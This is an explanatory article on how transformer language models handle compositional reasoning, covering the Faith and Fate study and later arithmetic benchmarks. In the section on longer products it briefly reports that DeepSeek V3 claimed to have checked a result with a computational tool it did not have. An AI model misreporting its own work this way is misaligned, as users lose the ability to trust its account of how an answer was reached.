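# Limits of transformer language models on compositional reasoning tasks

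## The 2023 study, its three tasks and the terms it uses

Compositional reasoning means solving a problem by combining simple operations, where later steps use the results of earlier ones. Long multiplication is an example. A pupil who knows the times tables up to nine, and who can add and carry, can multiply numbers of any length by repeating these few operations. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently about such methods, but researchers disagree about whether the models also learn them. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a well-known study of this question, tested language models on multiplication problems, logic grid puzzles and an optimization problem on short lists of numbers. It proposed that the models answer by matching fragments of computations from their training data instead of following a general procedure.

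### Authors, aims and hypotheses

The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. It has sixteen authors, of whom Nouha Dziri, Ximing Lu and Melanie Sclar share first authorship. Most of the sixteen worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, or at the University of Washington.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had impressed some researchers so much that they wrote of "sparks of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Yet it correctly answered only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplication problems, which people can solve once they know the basic rules. This contrast prompted Dziri and colleagues to ask whether such errors are incidental or point to more substantial limitations. In a plain-language account for the institute, also titled *Faith and fate*, Dziri (2023) wrote that another motive was that some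 people had come to believe transformers, the kind of neural network in question, could handle any task effortlessly.

Dziri and colleagues looked for full mastery, meaning 100% accuracy both on problems like those in training and on harder ones, whereas earlier work on multi-step problems had mostly tried to raise scores. By that standard, a model that solves nine out of ten long multiplications has not mastered multiplication, because someone who applied the rule correctly every time would solve all ten. The group's claim covers only transformers used "out-of-the-box", without a separate planning program or a procedure for revising their answers.

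Two hypotheses guided the experiments. One, the pattern-matching hypothesis, is that transformers reduce multi-step reasoning to linearized subgraph matching. This is the study's term for answering a new problem by recalling similar pieces of worked computations from training and joining them together, without applying the general rule. The shortcut gives quick, correct answers where the training data contains similar pieces, but fails on uncommon or more complex problems. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Dziri (2023) wrote that a task may therefore look complex but require little composition if the model can extract the solution from questions and answers in its training data.

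According to the error-propagation hypothesis, a mistake early in a long computation corrupts the steps that depend on it, so a correct final answer becomes less likely as the problem grows. This would affect even a model that had learned the right rule but sometimes misapplied it. Either hypothesis could therefore be true without the other. Pattern matching should make success more likely when a problem overlaps with the training data, while error propagation should produce written steps that apply correct operations to wrong inputs.

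The pattern-matching hypothesis belongs to a dispute older than transformers. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic: anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In their view, neural networks did not explain why such abilities come together, unless the networks merely implemented a system of symbols and rules. Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested networks for systematicity with SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into sequences of actions. The networks they trained did well on new commands that resembled the training commands, but failed badly when they had to combine a newly learned verb with familiar modifiers or produce longer sequences than any in training.

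### Language models, prompts and written steps

An autoregressive transformer writes text one token at a time. A token is a short string of characters, such as a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. Given all the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The model is called autoregressive because its output becomes part of its own input. It cannot go back and change a token, though it can write a correction later. A transformer is a network built from a stack of layers that combine information from different positions in the text through an operation called attention.

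The behaviour of the network depends on its parameters, which are numbers; large models have billions of them. During pre-training, developers adjust the parameters until the network predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. The parameters then stay fixed, so a deployed model does not learn in the usual machine-learning sense while it generates text, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. Users steer the model through the prompt, which is the text it continues.

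In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains only the task, such as a request to multiply 35 by 90. In few-shot prompting, it also contains some solved examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented GPT-3, typically used a few dozen; Dziri and colleagues used five for the optimization problem. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by continuing its training on examples of one task. It often gives the best scores on that task, but it needs many examples, and the model may learn something that holds only for the narrow range those examples cover. This risk is central to the 2023 study, which fine-tuned GPT-3 on small problems and then gave it larger ones.

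A model can give its answer at once or write out steps first. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) observed that language models did well on tasks they could complete "in one pass" but struggled with many-step computations, such as adding long integers or tracing what a computer program does. They trained transformers to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before the answer, which greatly improved performance. In the loop described above, any result the model has written down is available as input for all later tokens, so the network no longer has to carry out the whole computation internally before it writes the first digit of the answer.

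A chain of thought is any intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A scratchpad is stricter, because it sets out the steps of a particular algorithm in a fixed format. According to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a scratchpad stores intermediate values for later steps to reuse, while in a chain of thought they only appear one after another. The terms are used loosely. Gallagher (2024), in *Faith and Fate*, an explanation of the study for the company Answer.AI, remarks that the study's scratchpads could also be called "chain of thought". The fixed format helps experimenters because a short program can generate thousands of correct scratchpads and check a model's scratchpad line by line.

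In-distribution problems are new problems of the kinds and sizes that occurred in training; out-of-distribution problems lie outside that range. For the optimization problem, Dziri and colleagues trained models on lists of up to five numbers and reserved lists of six to ten numbers for the out-of-distribution test. A general procedure works at any length, whereas remembered cases help only within the range of the training data. Success on longer problems is therefore fairly good evidence of a general procedure. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model may lack the procedure or may have it and make a mistake in the extra steps. For GPT-4 as OpenAI released it, outsiders also cannot inspect the training text, so they cannot tell for certain which multiplication problems occurred in it.

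### Computation graphs

Dziri and colleagues describe every problem by a computation graph, a diagram of one run of an algorithm. Each node is a value from the run, and arrows lead to it from the values the algorithm used to compute it. They use these graphs because the number of digits is a crude measure of how hard a multiplication is and can't be used to compare it with a logic puzzle.

Let A be a deterministic algorithm and x its input. The computation graph of A on x is G = (V, E, s, op), where V is the set of nodes and E is the set of arrows. The function s gives each node its value, and op gives the primitive operation that produced it. The arrows never form a loop. Source nodes, which have no incoming arrows, hold the input. If a node v has parents u₁, …, uⱼ, its value is s(v) = f(u₁, …, uⱼ), where f = op(v) is a single primitive operation. One final node, with no outgoing arrows,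 holds the answer.

The paper's example computes 7 × 49 by long multiplication, using five primitives: one-digit multiplication, sum, remainder after division by ten ("mod 10"), carry, and concatenation, which places digits side by side. The algorithm multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, which it splits into the digit 3 and the carry 6. It then multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, which it splits into 8 and 2. Next, it adds each column. The units column contains only the 3. In the tens column, 8 and 6 make 14, which leaves 4 and carries 1. In the hundreds column, 2 and 1 make 3. Concatenating 3, 4 and 3 gives 343. The table lists all fourteen nodes. A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input, and its distance is the length of the shortest.

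| Node | Operation | Parents | Layer | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 4 and 9 | input | none | 0 | 0 |
| 63 | one-digit multiplication | 7, 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 28 | one-digit multiplication | 7, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (units) | mod 10 | 63 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | carry | 63 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | mod 10 | 28 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | carry | 28 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | sum | 8, 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 (tens) | mod 10 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | carry | 14 | 4 | 4 |
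| 3 (hundreds) | sum | 2, 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 343 | concatenation | 3, 4, 3 | 6 | 3 |

Reasoning depth is the highest layer number in the graph, here 6. The longest path runs from 9 through 63, 6, 14, 1 and the hundreds digit 3 to 343. This path follows the carries, and each step on it can start only after the previous one has finished. Average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, here 14/6, or about 2.3. It would be close to 1 if every step in the computation depended on the one before.

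Reasoning width is the most common distance in the graph. In the example, three nodes lie at distance 0, two at distance 1, four at distance 2, three at distance 3 and two at distance 4, so the width is 2. Dziri and colleagues intend the measure to reflect how many values a solver must hold in parallel, and Gallagher explains it to lay readers in those terms. The definition fits that intention only loosely, because the load on memory seems to depend on how many nodes lie at the most common distance (four in the example), not on the distance itself. Average parallelism is easier to interpret.

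The graph also describes an algorithm more than a problem. Someone who computes 7 × 50 − 7 reaches 343 in fewer steps, with a different graph, and a neural network might use yet another method internally. Dziri and colleagues could not access the models' internal activations, so they could compare only the written steps with the graph. They acknowledge that other ways of writing out the steps might give different results.

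A language model can produce a graph only as a sequence of text. The text must list the values in topological order, which means that each value comes after its parents. In the example, 63 and 28 can come in either order, but 14 must come after both. A scratchpad describes the values in words, in a topological order.

The nodes 7, 4 and 28, with the arrows between them, form a small graph inside the larger one, which is the "subgraph" in "linearized subgraph matching". Gallagher points out that a model that multiplies 7 by 49 wrongly but gets 7 × 4 = 28 right on the way may simply be remembering that product from training. The pattern-matching hypothesis extends this explanation from single products to larger pieces of the graph. The same multiplication can illustrate error propagation. If the model writes 7 × 9 = 53 and does everything else correctly, the units digit is still 3, but the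 carry is now 5, the tens column gives 13, and the answer comes out as 333 instead of 343.

### The three tasks

Dziri and colleagues wanted tasks that require strict step-by-step reasoning and have exactly one correct answer, so that grading would be objective. They also needed to be able to adjust the size of the problems, from ones that any model should solve to ones well beyond its training. Each task also needed a known algorithm, because without one they could not build a computation graph or check the intermediate steps.

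The multiplication problems use two numbers with up to five digits each. Excluding zero, there are 81 ordered pairs of one-digit numbers and 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers. Long multiplication of a k₁-digit number by a k₂-digit number takes k₁ × k₂ one-digit products, so the largest problems need 25, plus the carries and the final addition.

The sample scratchpad in the paper computes 35 × 90. It starts with the 0 of 90, notes that 0 × 5 = 0 and 0 × 3 = 0, and records the partial product A = 0. It then moves to the 9. Since 9 × 5 = 45, it writes 5 and carries 4; since 9 × 3 + 4 = 31, the second partial product is B = 315. The last line shifts and adds the two: 0 × 1 + 315 × 10 = 3150. The paper uses this format because it gave the best results of several tried, from wordy to terse. The scratchpad writes out each one-digit product with its carry but adds the partial products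 in a single line, although the graph for 7 × 49 breaks that addition into columns. In the same format, a five-digit multiplier leaves five partial products to add with no written carries.

A **logic grid puzzle**, often called Einstein's puzzle, has a row of K houses, each with one value for each of M attributes, such as the owner's name, sport and car. No two houses share a value. The solver must fill in a table of K rows and M columns from clues in ordinary language. Before any clues are given, there are (K!)ᴹ possible tables: 216 for three houses with three attributes, and about 25 billion for five houses with five.

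The puzzle generator first fills a table at random. It then generates every true clue of the permitted types and deletes redundant clues at random, leaving a set that has only one solution. The main experiments use four types of clue: a value belongs to a numbered house, two values belong to the same house, one value is directly to the left of another, or two values are in neighbouring houses.

A small example from the paper has three houses, numbered from left to right. The owners are Peter, Eric and Arnold, the sports are soccer, tennis and basketball, and the cars are a Tesla, a Ford and a Camry. The clues, slightly shortened, are these:

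1. The Ford owner loves tennis.
2. Arnold lives in house 3.
3. The Camry owner lives directly to the left of the Ford owner.
4. Eric owns the Camry.
5. Eric loves basketball.
6. The tennis lover and the soccer lover are neighbours.

The algorithm behind the computation graph has a single primitive, which the authors call the elimination function. At each step it fills the cell or cells that require the fewest clues. It tries every remaining clue on its own, then every pair, then larger combinations, until some cell has only one possible value. On the example it proceeds as follows:

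- Clue 2 alone puts Arnold in house 3.
- No other single clue now fills a cell, so the algorithm turns to pairs. By clue 6 tennis and soccer are in neighbouring houses, which leaves basketball at one end of the row. By clue 5 basketball belongs to Eric, and since Arnold occupies house 3, Eric must live in house 1. Peter gets house 2.
- Clue 4 puts the Camry in house 1.
- Clue 3 puts the Ford in house 2, and the Tesla is left for house 3.
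- Clue 1 assigns tennis to house 2, and soccer is left for house 3.

| House | Name | Sport | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eric | basketball | Camry |
| 2 | Peter | tennis | Ford |
| 3 | Arnold | soccer | Tesla |

In the computation graph, the clues are the source nodes, each partly filled table is an intermediate node, and the complete table is the final node. The authors concede that this may not be the most efficient way to solve a puzzle, but they chose it because the steps are easy to put into words. A step in the multiplication graph produces one number through a single elementary operation, whereas a step in the puzzle graph produces a whole table and can involve several inferences that the graph does not show separately, as the step from clues 5 and 6 does. Equal graph depths in the two tasks therefore do not imply equal difficulty.

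The **dynamic programming** task is to choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are adjacent in the list. Dynamic programming solves a large problem by solving smaller problems of the same form and storing their solutions for reuse. The task is an easy special case of the maximum weighted independent set problem, a famous hard problem in which the objects to choose from form an arbitrary network instead of a list. The numbers are integers from −5 to 5, so there are 11ⁿ lists of length n.

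Taking the largest number first does not always work. In the list [4, 5, 4] that rule picks the 5 and blocks both fours, which together make 8. The dynamic programming solution works backwards from the end of the list. Write aᵢ for the number at position i and dpᵢ for the largest sum available from position i onwards. Either the best choice leaves out aᵢ, and the sum is whatever the rest of the list offers from the next position, or it includes aᵢ, loses the next number and continues from the one after. Choosing nothing gives 0. Hence

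`dp_i = max(dp_{i+1}, a_i + dp_{i+2}, 0)`

For a list of n numbers the recursion starts from dpₙ = max(aₙ, 0) and dpₙ₋₁ = max(aₙ₋₁, aₙ, 0). The paper's worked example is the list [3, 2, 1, 5, 2]:

| Position i | aᵢ | Calculation | dpᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | max(2, 0) | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | max(5, 2, 0) | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | max(5, 1 + 2, 0) | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | max(5, 2 + 5, 0) | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | max(7, 3 + 5, 0) | 8 |

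The largest possible sum is 8. To find the numbers that produce it, the algorithm now moves forwards through the list. It selects a number if doing so attains the stored maximum and it did not select the previous number. At position 1, 3 + 5 equals the stored 8, so it takes the 3, which rules out position 2. At position 3, 1 + 2 is less than the stored 5, so it leaves out the 1. At position 4 it takes the 5, which rules out the final 2. The required output marks chosen numbers with 1 and the others with 2, so the answer is [1, 2, 2, 1, 2]. If several selections reach the same sum, the correct output is the one that comes first in lexicographic (dictionary) order, so there is only one correct answer.

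The source nodes of the graph are the numbers in the list, and the primitives are sums, maxima and simple logical tests. The algorithm is designed to produce a graph of the same shape for all lists of the same length, so depth and width depend only on length. A program fills in the scratchpads from a template. When a number is left out, the template always gives two reasons joined by "or": the sums differ, or the previous number is already in the selection. For position 2 of the example, the scratchpad therefore contains "7 != 2 + 5", where "!=" means "is not equal to". This statement is false, and the sentence containing it is true only because the other reason holds. Training on these scratchpads thus exposes a model to false arithmetic inside correct solutions.

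## Arithmetic by prompted models, from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

### The 2023 tests

From January to May 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested five models on their tasks: OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4, and two models with published parameters, Meta's LLaMA and Google's Flan-T5. Each model answered 500 test problems per task. The software drew each token at random from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability was at least 70%. Chance could therefore affect an answer only where no single token had a probability of at least 70%.

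With only the question in the prompt, ChatGPT correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. This gap is too small to rank the two models, because a difference of up to about six points could easily be chance even if all 500 problems had been of this size. Problem size had a much larger effect, with accuracy falling from nearly perfect on the smallest products to nearly zero on the largest.

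Accuracy also fell as average parallelism rose. For multiplication, this largely repeats the finding that accuracy falls as numbers get longer, because longer numbers add nodes to the computation graph faster than they add depth. In the dynamic programming task, average parallelism depends only on the length of the list. The measure helps to compare tasks, but the correlation doesn't show that parallel steps cause more errors than the number of steps does.

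Solved examples in the prompt helped little if they gave only questions and answers. The multiplication prompt even described long multiplication in words before giving examples such as "22 times 2" with the answer 44. Examples with complete scratchpads raised GPT-4's accuracy at most problem sizes, compared with both the bare question and examples without steps, but accuracy still fell to zero on the hardest problems. One reason may be that the scratchpad leaves out the carries when it adds the partial products.

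Dziri and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, suggesting that writing token by token is a fundamental obstacle that step-by-step instructions cannot remove. The prompting results alone don't establish this, since they come from one scratchpad format and from models that had little practice in long written calculations. The group considered lack of practice as an explanation, so it then trained GPT-3 on the tasks.

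In the dynamic programming task, which asks for the non-adjacent numbers in a list with the largest sum, GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-3 did worse as the lists grew longer, while LLaMA and Flan-T5 scored near zero at every length. Examples without steps again helped very little, and scratchpads again improved GPT-4's results at most lengths. The basic prompt stated the task and the output format but no method, so a model could fail either by choosing a wrong method or by making a mistake in carrying it out.

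The marking was also strict because dictionary order decided ties. In the list [4, −1, 0], the largest sum is 4, and many people would choose only the 4, which gives [1, 2, 2]. But adding the zero doesn't change the sum, and [1, 2, 1] comes earlier in dictionary order, so it is the only correct answer. About 38% of all five-number lists in the study's range contain at least one zero, though not every zero creates a tie. In some of the errors, therefore, the model may have found the right sum but failed to apply the tie rule. On the other hand, a list of five numbers has only 13 permitted selections, so a random guess among them would be right about 8% of the time. A list of ten numbers has 144.

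### Longer products, 2024 to 2026

Later tests mostly used multiplication, and models' scores rose quickly. In October 2024, Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, described his tests in an interview for the university's *Q&A with the Experts*. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard model, struggled even with four-digit multiplication, while OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, struggled only beyond nine digits. Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Long multiplication of two nine-digit numbers takes 81 one-digit products, compared with 16 for two four-digit numbers.

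Deng values multiplication as a test because it requires a model to apply known principles to new cases. In the longer version of the interview, AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), he compares the models with a high school student who has learned to multiply nine-digit numbers and can easily move on to ten. The student's method would carry over, but the student would also make more slips on the longer problem. Similarly, a model that uses a correct method but has a small chance of error at each step should get gradually worse as numbers grow, while one that has only learned particular sizes should fail abruptly beyond them. To tell these apart, a tester needs to measure accuracy at many sizes and know something about the training data.

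The informal check *LLM Mental Math* (2025) covers more models with fewer problems. It has seven multiplication problems, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, and now gives each model five tries at each. In May 2025 OpenAI's reasoning models solved all but the largest, which no model solved, though DeepSeek's standard model V3 beat its reasoning model R1. In June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10.

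The improvement on the nine-digit product is less certain than it looks. The true answer is 121,932,631,112,635,269. The 2025 run compared answers with a value that JavaScript had rounded, because its standard number type cannot represent every integer above about nine quadrillion exactly, so the run might have marked a correct answer wrong. The 2026 run used the right value but did not retest the older models. The problem is also an odd choice, because the digits of its factors run down from nine and up from one, and such a product may well appear in training data. Five correct tries are good evidence that a model answers this question consistently, but weaker evidence that it can multiply nine-digit numbers in general.

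The models in this check could write out steps, and some transcripts contain shortcuts that people use. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766 to simplify a multiplication. DeepSeek V3 wrote that it had confirmed a result with a "reliable computational tool", although it had none. A model's written method is therefore not always an accurate account of how it reached its answer.

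In April 2026, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak published a much larger test, *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*. They built 10,000 multiplication problems and presented each as text, as an image and, where possible, as audio. They measure difficulty by "arithmetic load", the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of those digits that are not zero. The load of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16. Zeros lower the load because they reduce the work, so 4,000 × 3,000 counts as easier than 4,217 × 3,586. For two numbers of d digits each, without zeros, the load is (2d)².

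For every model they fitted a curve that predicts the chance of a correct answer from the load. The curves for problems written in numerals imply these accuracies for two numbers of equal length without zeros:

| Model | 3 digits (load 36) | 4 digits (load 64) | 5 digits (load 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 21% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
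| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | under 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97% | 72% | 8% |

These values are smoothed, and load explains only about 40 to 65% of the variation in the underlying results, so individual entries could be fairly inaccurate. They are consistent with Deng's observation that GPT-4o has trouble from four digits on. They also put GPT-4o far above the 59% GPT-4 scored on three-digit products in 2023, though the two studies used different prompts and mixes of problems.

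When Balter and colleagues asked the models only to read the problems, the models were right more than 99% of the time in every format, so misreading the numbers does not explain the failures. Multiplication accuracy was lower in some formats, and lowest when an image showed the numbers spelled out as words, but it fell steeply in every format as the load grew.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did not fit the pattern. It made no mistakes up to a load of 100, so Balter and colleagues extended the range to 400. Its accuracy began to fall at a load of around 360, for example on 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also wrote at least ten times as much text as the other models and took more than an hour per format, while the others took minutes. The most likely explanation by far is that it worked the problems out step by step before answering.

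Comparing the two 2026 tests supports this reading. In the informal June check, GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5.4, got 30 of 35 answers right. At least 15 of those must have come from the four largest products, the easiest of which has a load of 81. The curve for the full-size GPT-5.4 gives about 12% accuracy at that load and almost none beyond it. A smaller model is unlikely to be so much better at multiplication than its larger relative, so the two tests probably let the models write different amounts of reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the opposite discrepancy. It made no errors on five-digit numbers in the large test but lost five of 35 points in the June check. A score such as "68% on four-digit products" depends on the prompt and settings as well as the model, and is hard to interpret without the settings.

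Gemini 3.1 Pro also writes token by token, which the 2023 argument treated as an obstacle, yet it got every five-digit product in the test right. Either the obstacle appears only on much larger problems than the 2023 results suggested, or extensive training in written reasoning largely removes it.

Balter and colleagues also tried to find out which method the models favour. In two Qwen models, they measured the probability of short openings such as "Column method: start with the ones digits". Other openings proposed splitting one factor into parts (47 × 36 as 40 × 36 + 7 × 36) or rounding and correcting (49 × 51 as 50² − 1). Splitting was the most probable of the three methods in both models. But its lead in the smaller model was slight when the problem was given as text, and in the larger model a neutral opening that named no method was more probable than any of the three. The researchers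 note that this technique measures how well a text suits the model and does not directly show the procedure the network follows. When they then trained small add-ons to push the models towards one method, answers that changed nearly always changed for the worse. An add-on that taught only the style of written reasoning did similar damage, so the harm can't be attributed to choosing the wrong method.

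### Answers without written steps

Some testers forbid written steps to see what a model can do before writing the first digit. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, sent GPT-5.2 multiplication problems with the instruction "Answer with only the integer." He reports the "zero-error horizon" rather than an average score. This horizon is the largest problem size up to which a model gets every problem right. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers.

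GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 126, meaning that it solved all 15,876 products of numbers from 1 to 126. It then answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. GPT-4 could not have matched this in 2023. Because a single error ends the horizon, it does not measure how accurate GPT-5.2 is beyond 126, and the model may get nearly all three-digit products right.

A model with high average accuracy can still make errors on small problems. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model that Sato studied in more detail, got 98.6% of all products up to 99 × 99 right, yet its horizon was only 42. This is his main reason for preferring the horizon in safety-critical work, where a single mistake on an easy problem may matter more than the average. But the horizon is unstable. Qwen2.5-3B had a lower horizon than the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B (15 against 20) although its accuracy was higher, and the horizon of the 14-billion-parameter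 version varied between 26 and 43 over five wordings of the same request. A model is therefore known to be reliable within its horizon only for the prompt that was tested.

GPT-5.2 failed on even smaller problems of other kinds. It gave the wrong answer when asked whether the string 11000 contains an odd or an even number of ones, and it accepted an unbalanced string of eleven parentheses as balanced. In January 2026, the version that reasons before answering often made the same mistake about the parentheses. This is evidence against any simple rule that a chain of thought makes short calculations reliable.

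A model's errors give some evidence of how it arrives at an answer. Sato points out that the smallest Qwen2.5 model answered 2 for 1 × 1, as if it had added. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 1,006 for 34 × 29 instead of 986. The last digit is right and the answer is 20 too high, much like the result of a person's slip in carrying. Sato takes this as a sign that the larger model has learned the rules but applied them incorrectly. One example can only suggest this, because a model that estimates the size of the product and works out its last digit separately could make the same error.

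*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) examined such errors by testing five small open models, of roughly three billion parameters or fewer, on 16,991 products ranging from one-digit pairs to three digits by four. The prompt was little more than the two numbers and an equals sign, and the models could write at most ten tokens, which left no room for working. Overall accuracy ranged from 25% for Llama-3.2-3B to 61% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. The larger Qwen3.5-2B scored 56% overall, but only 26.5% on products of two three-digit numbers. A small model of 2026 that answers without working can therefore still do worse than GPT-4 did in 2023.

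The wrong answers were close to the correct ones, with Qwen3.5-2B's off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, it was off by an even amount in 92.7% of cases, against about 44% for random errors. An 8 might become a 6 or a 4, but seldom a 7. In the highest columns of the longest products, wrong digits were typically off by one. Bolton and colleagues suspect that the network represents a digit's parity more robustly than its value, and they propose experiments on its internals to check this. The parity pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, so it can't be a general feature of how transformers multiply.

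At nearly every size, answers were correct most often for products that need no carries, less often for those with one or two, and least often for those with more. Bolton and colleagues had expected errors to cluster where the sum of the columns to the right lies just above or just below the point at which a carry is due, as Wen and others had found in ten-digit addition. Multiplication errors did not cluster in this way, probably because every column of a product mixes several partial products and their carries. Addition separates these two sources of difficulty better, since each column needs only one small sum.

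### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), from Google, gives the fullest account of errors in addition. It covers seven systems: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed to run code, and Gemma 3 27B. Each system added 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with both numbers the same length, for a total of 10,000 additions per system. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer."

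A program marked the replies leniently. It removed commas and picked the string of digits closest to the correct sum, so a reply with several numbers counted as correct if one of them was. Even so, the accuracy of every system without code dropped far below 100% as the numbers grew, and most made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. Other wordings of the prompt did not raise the scores significantly.

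Most of the errors fall into two classes. In a **misalignment error**, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right by one or more places. For example, the correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting 555,555 one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. The group counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by a shift of up to ten places in either direction. A random wrong answer would pass this test only about 0.002% of the time.

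A **close carry error** is a wrong carry from a column that sums to 9 or 10. In 10 + 19, the units sum to 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 29. A model that carries anyway gives an answer starting with 3. In 11 + 19, the units sum to 10, so the answer is 30, and a model that omits the carry gives an answer starting with 2. The group counted an answer as a close carry error if its first wrong digit from the left was one too large and the column to the right of that digit summed to 9, or if the digit was one too small and that column summed to 10.

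For each model, the table gives the share of errors that fall into either of these two classes and the number of digits per token.

| Model | Misalignment or close carry | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while misalignment was the main problem for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, 9,347 wrong answers fitted only the close carry pattern, 8,081 fitted only misalignment, and 543 fitted both. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct sum and occasionally ran to thousands of digits.

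The last column matters because a model receives tokens, not digits. OpenAI's software splits a long number from the left into groups of three digits, and any remaining one or two digits form a shorter token, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. The value of the token 123 depends on how many digits follow it. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token, so it sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Misaligned answers were most often shifted by three places, the width of a full token, for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, and by one place for the Gemini models and Gemma.

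Anthropic has not published the tokenizer of Claude Opus 4.1, the program that splits its text into tokens. Bie and colleagues inferred how it splits numbers from the token counts that Anthropic's counting service reports for numbers of different lengths, and they inferred Gemini 2.5's scheme in the same way. When Singh and Strouse (2024) put separators into numbers so that the groups of three digits started from the right, GPT-4's accuracy improved, which is further evidence that the grouping matters. Three-digit tokens do not explain all misalignment, however, because the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall. Longer tokens may even help if they are all the same length.

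Errors at close carries followed a different pattern, often close to that of a random process in which the model fails at every close carry with the same probability p, whatever happened before. Bie and colleagues tested this on additions with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long because roughly one column in five produces a close carry when the digits are random. They counted how many close carries a model got right before its first error on one. Under the random process, the chance of getting all 15 right is (1 − p)¹⁵, or about 74% if p is 2%. The observed counts were closest to the prediction for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the number.

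Bie and colleagues conclude that current models have not found a reliable way to add and rely on error-prone strategies. The location of the errors is better evidence for this than the fact that errors occur. Independent slips alone would not support the conclusion, because people who know long addition also make them. Someone who adds from right to left already knows the carry on reaching each column, so column sums of 9 and 10 pose no special difficulty. A model that writes the leftmost digit first has to estimate whether a carry will arrive from columns it has not written yet, and that estimate should go wrong on borderline sums. The errors therefore suggest that the models did not use ordinary column addition for these answers, or at least did not carry it out in full.

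It is unclear how far this applies to models that reason before answering. The paper describes its subjects as frontier reasoning models but does not report the reasoning effort setting or the amount of hidden reasoning. The instruction "Write just the answer" restricts the visible reply, but a model such as GPT-5 can still write a long chain of thought before it, or none. The study shows that the models were unreliable when given a short, natural request, but not how well they add when they have to write out every column or what further training would achieve. Bie and colleagues think that training on the task could probably fix these particular errors.

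### Calculation by code

Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the exception in the Google study. It usually wrote a short Python script, ran it and reported the result. Its accuracy stayed high up to 100 digits, where the same model without code often failed. It still made some errors, either because it did not use the tool or because it copied the tool's answer incorrectly.

Bolton and colleagues note that production models often use tools for larger calculations. This is usually better for people who only need the answer, but a correct answer is then evidence that the system recognized a calculation, wrote a correct expression for it and passed on the result, not that the network can multiply.

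Sato accepts that a model which always calls a calculator might have an unlimited zero-error horizon, but gives several reasons to test models without one. A model may skip the calculator because a product is small, and get it wrong. In a long task, it may skip calls to save time or space. Tool results also look unlike most of the text in a model's pre-training data, and other researchers have found that models' uncertainty about the next token rises markedly just after a tool call.

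Dziri and colleagues limited their claim to transformers working without help such as code, and recommended combining them with other modules for problems with many steps. High scores from models that run code are therefore compatible with the 2023 conclusions. The challenge to those conclusions comes from models that write out a long calculation themselves and get it right, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with every product up to five digits.

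## Logic grid puzzles and other search problems given to prompted models

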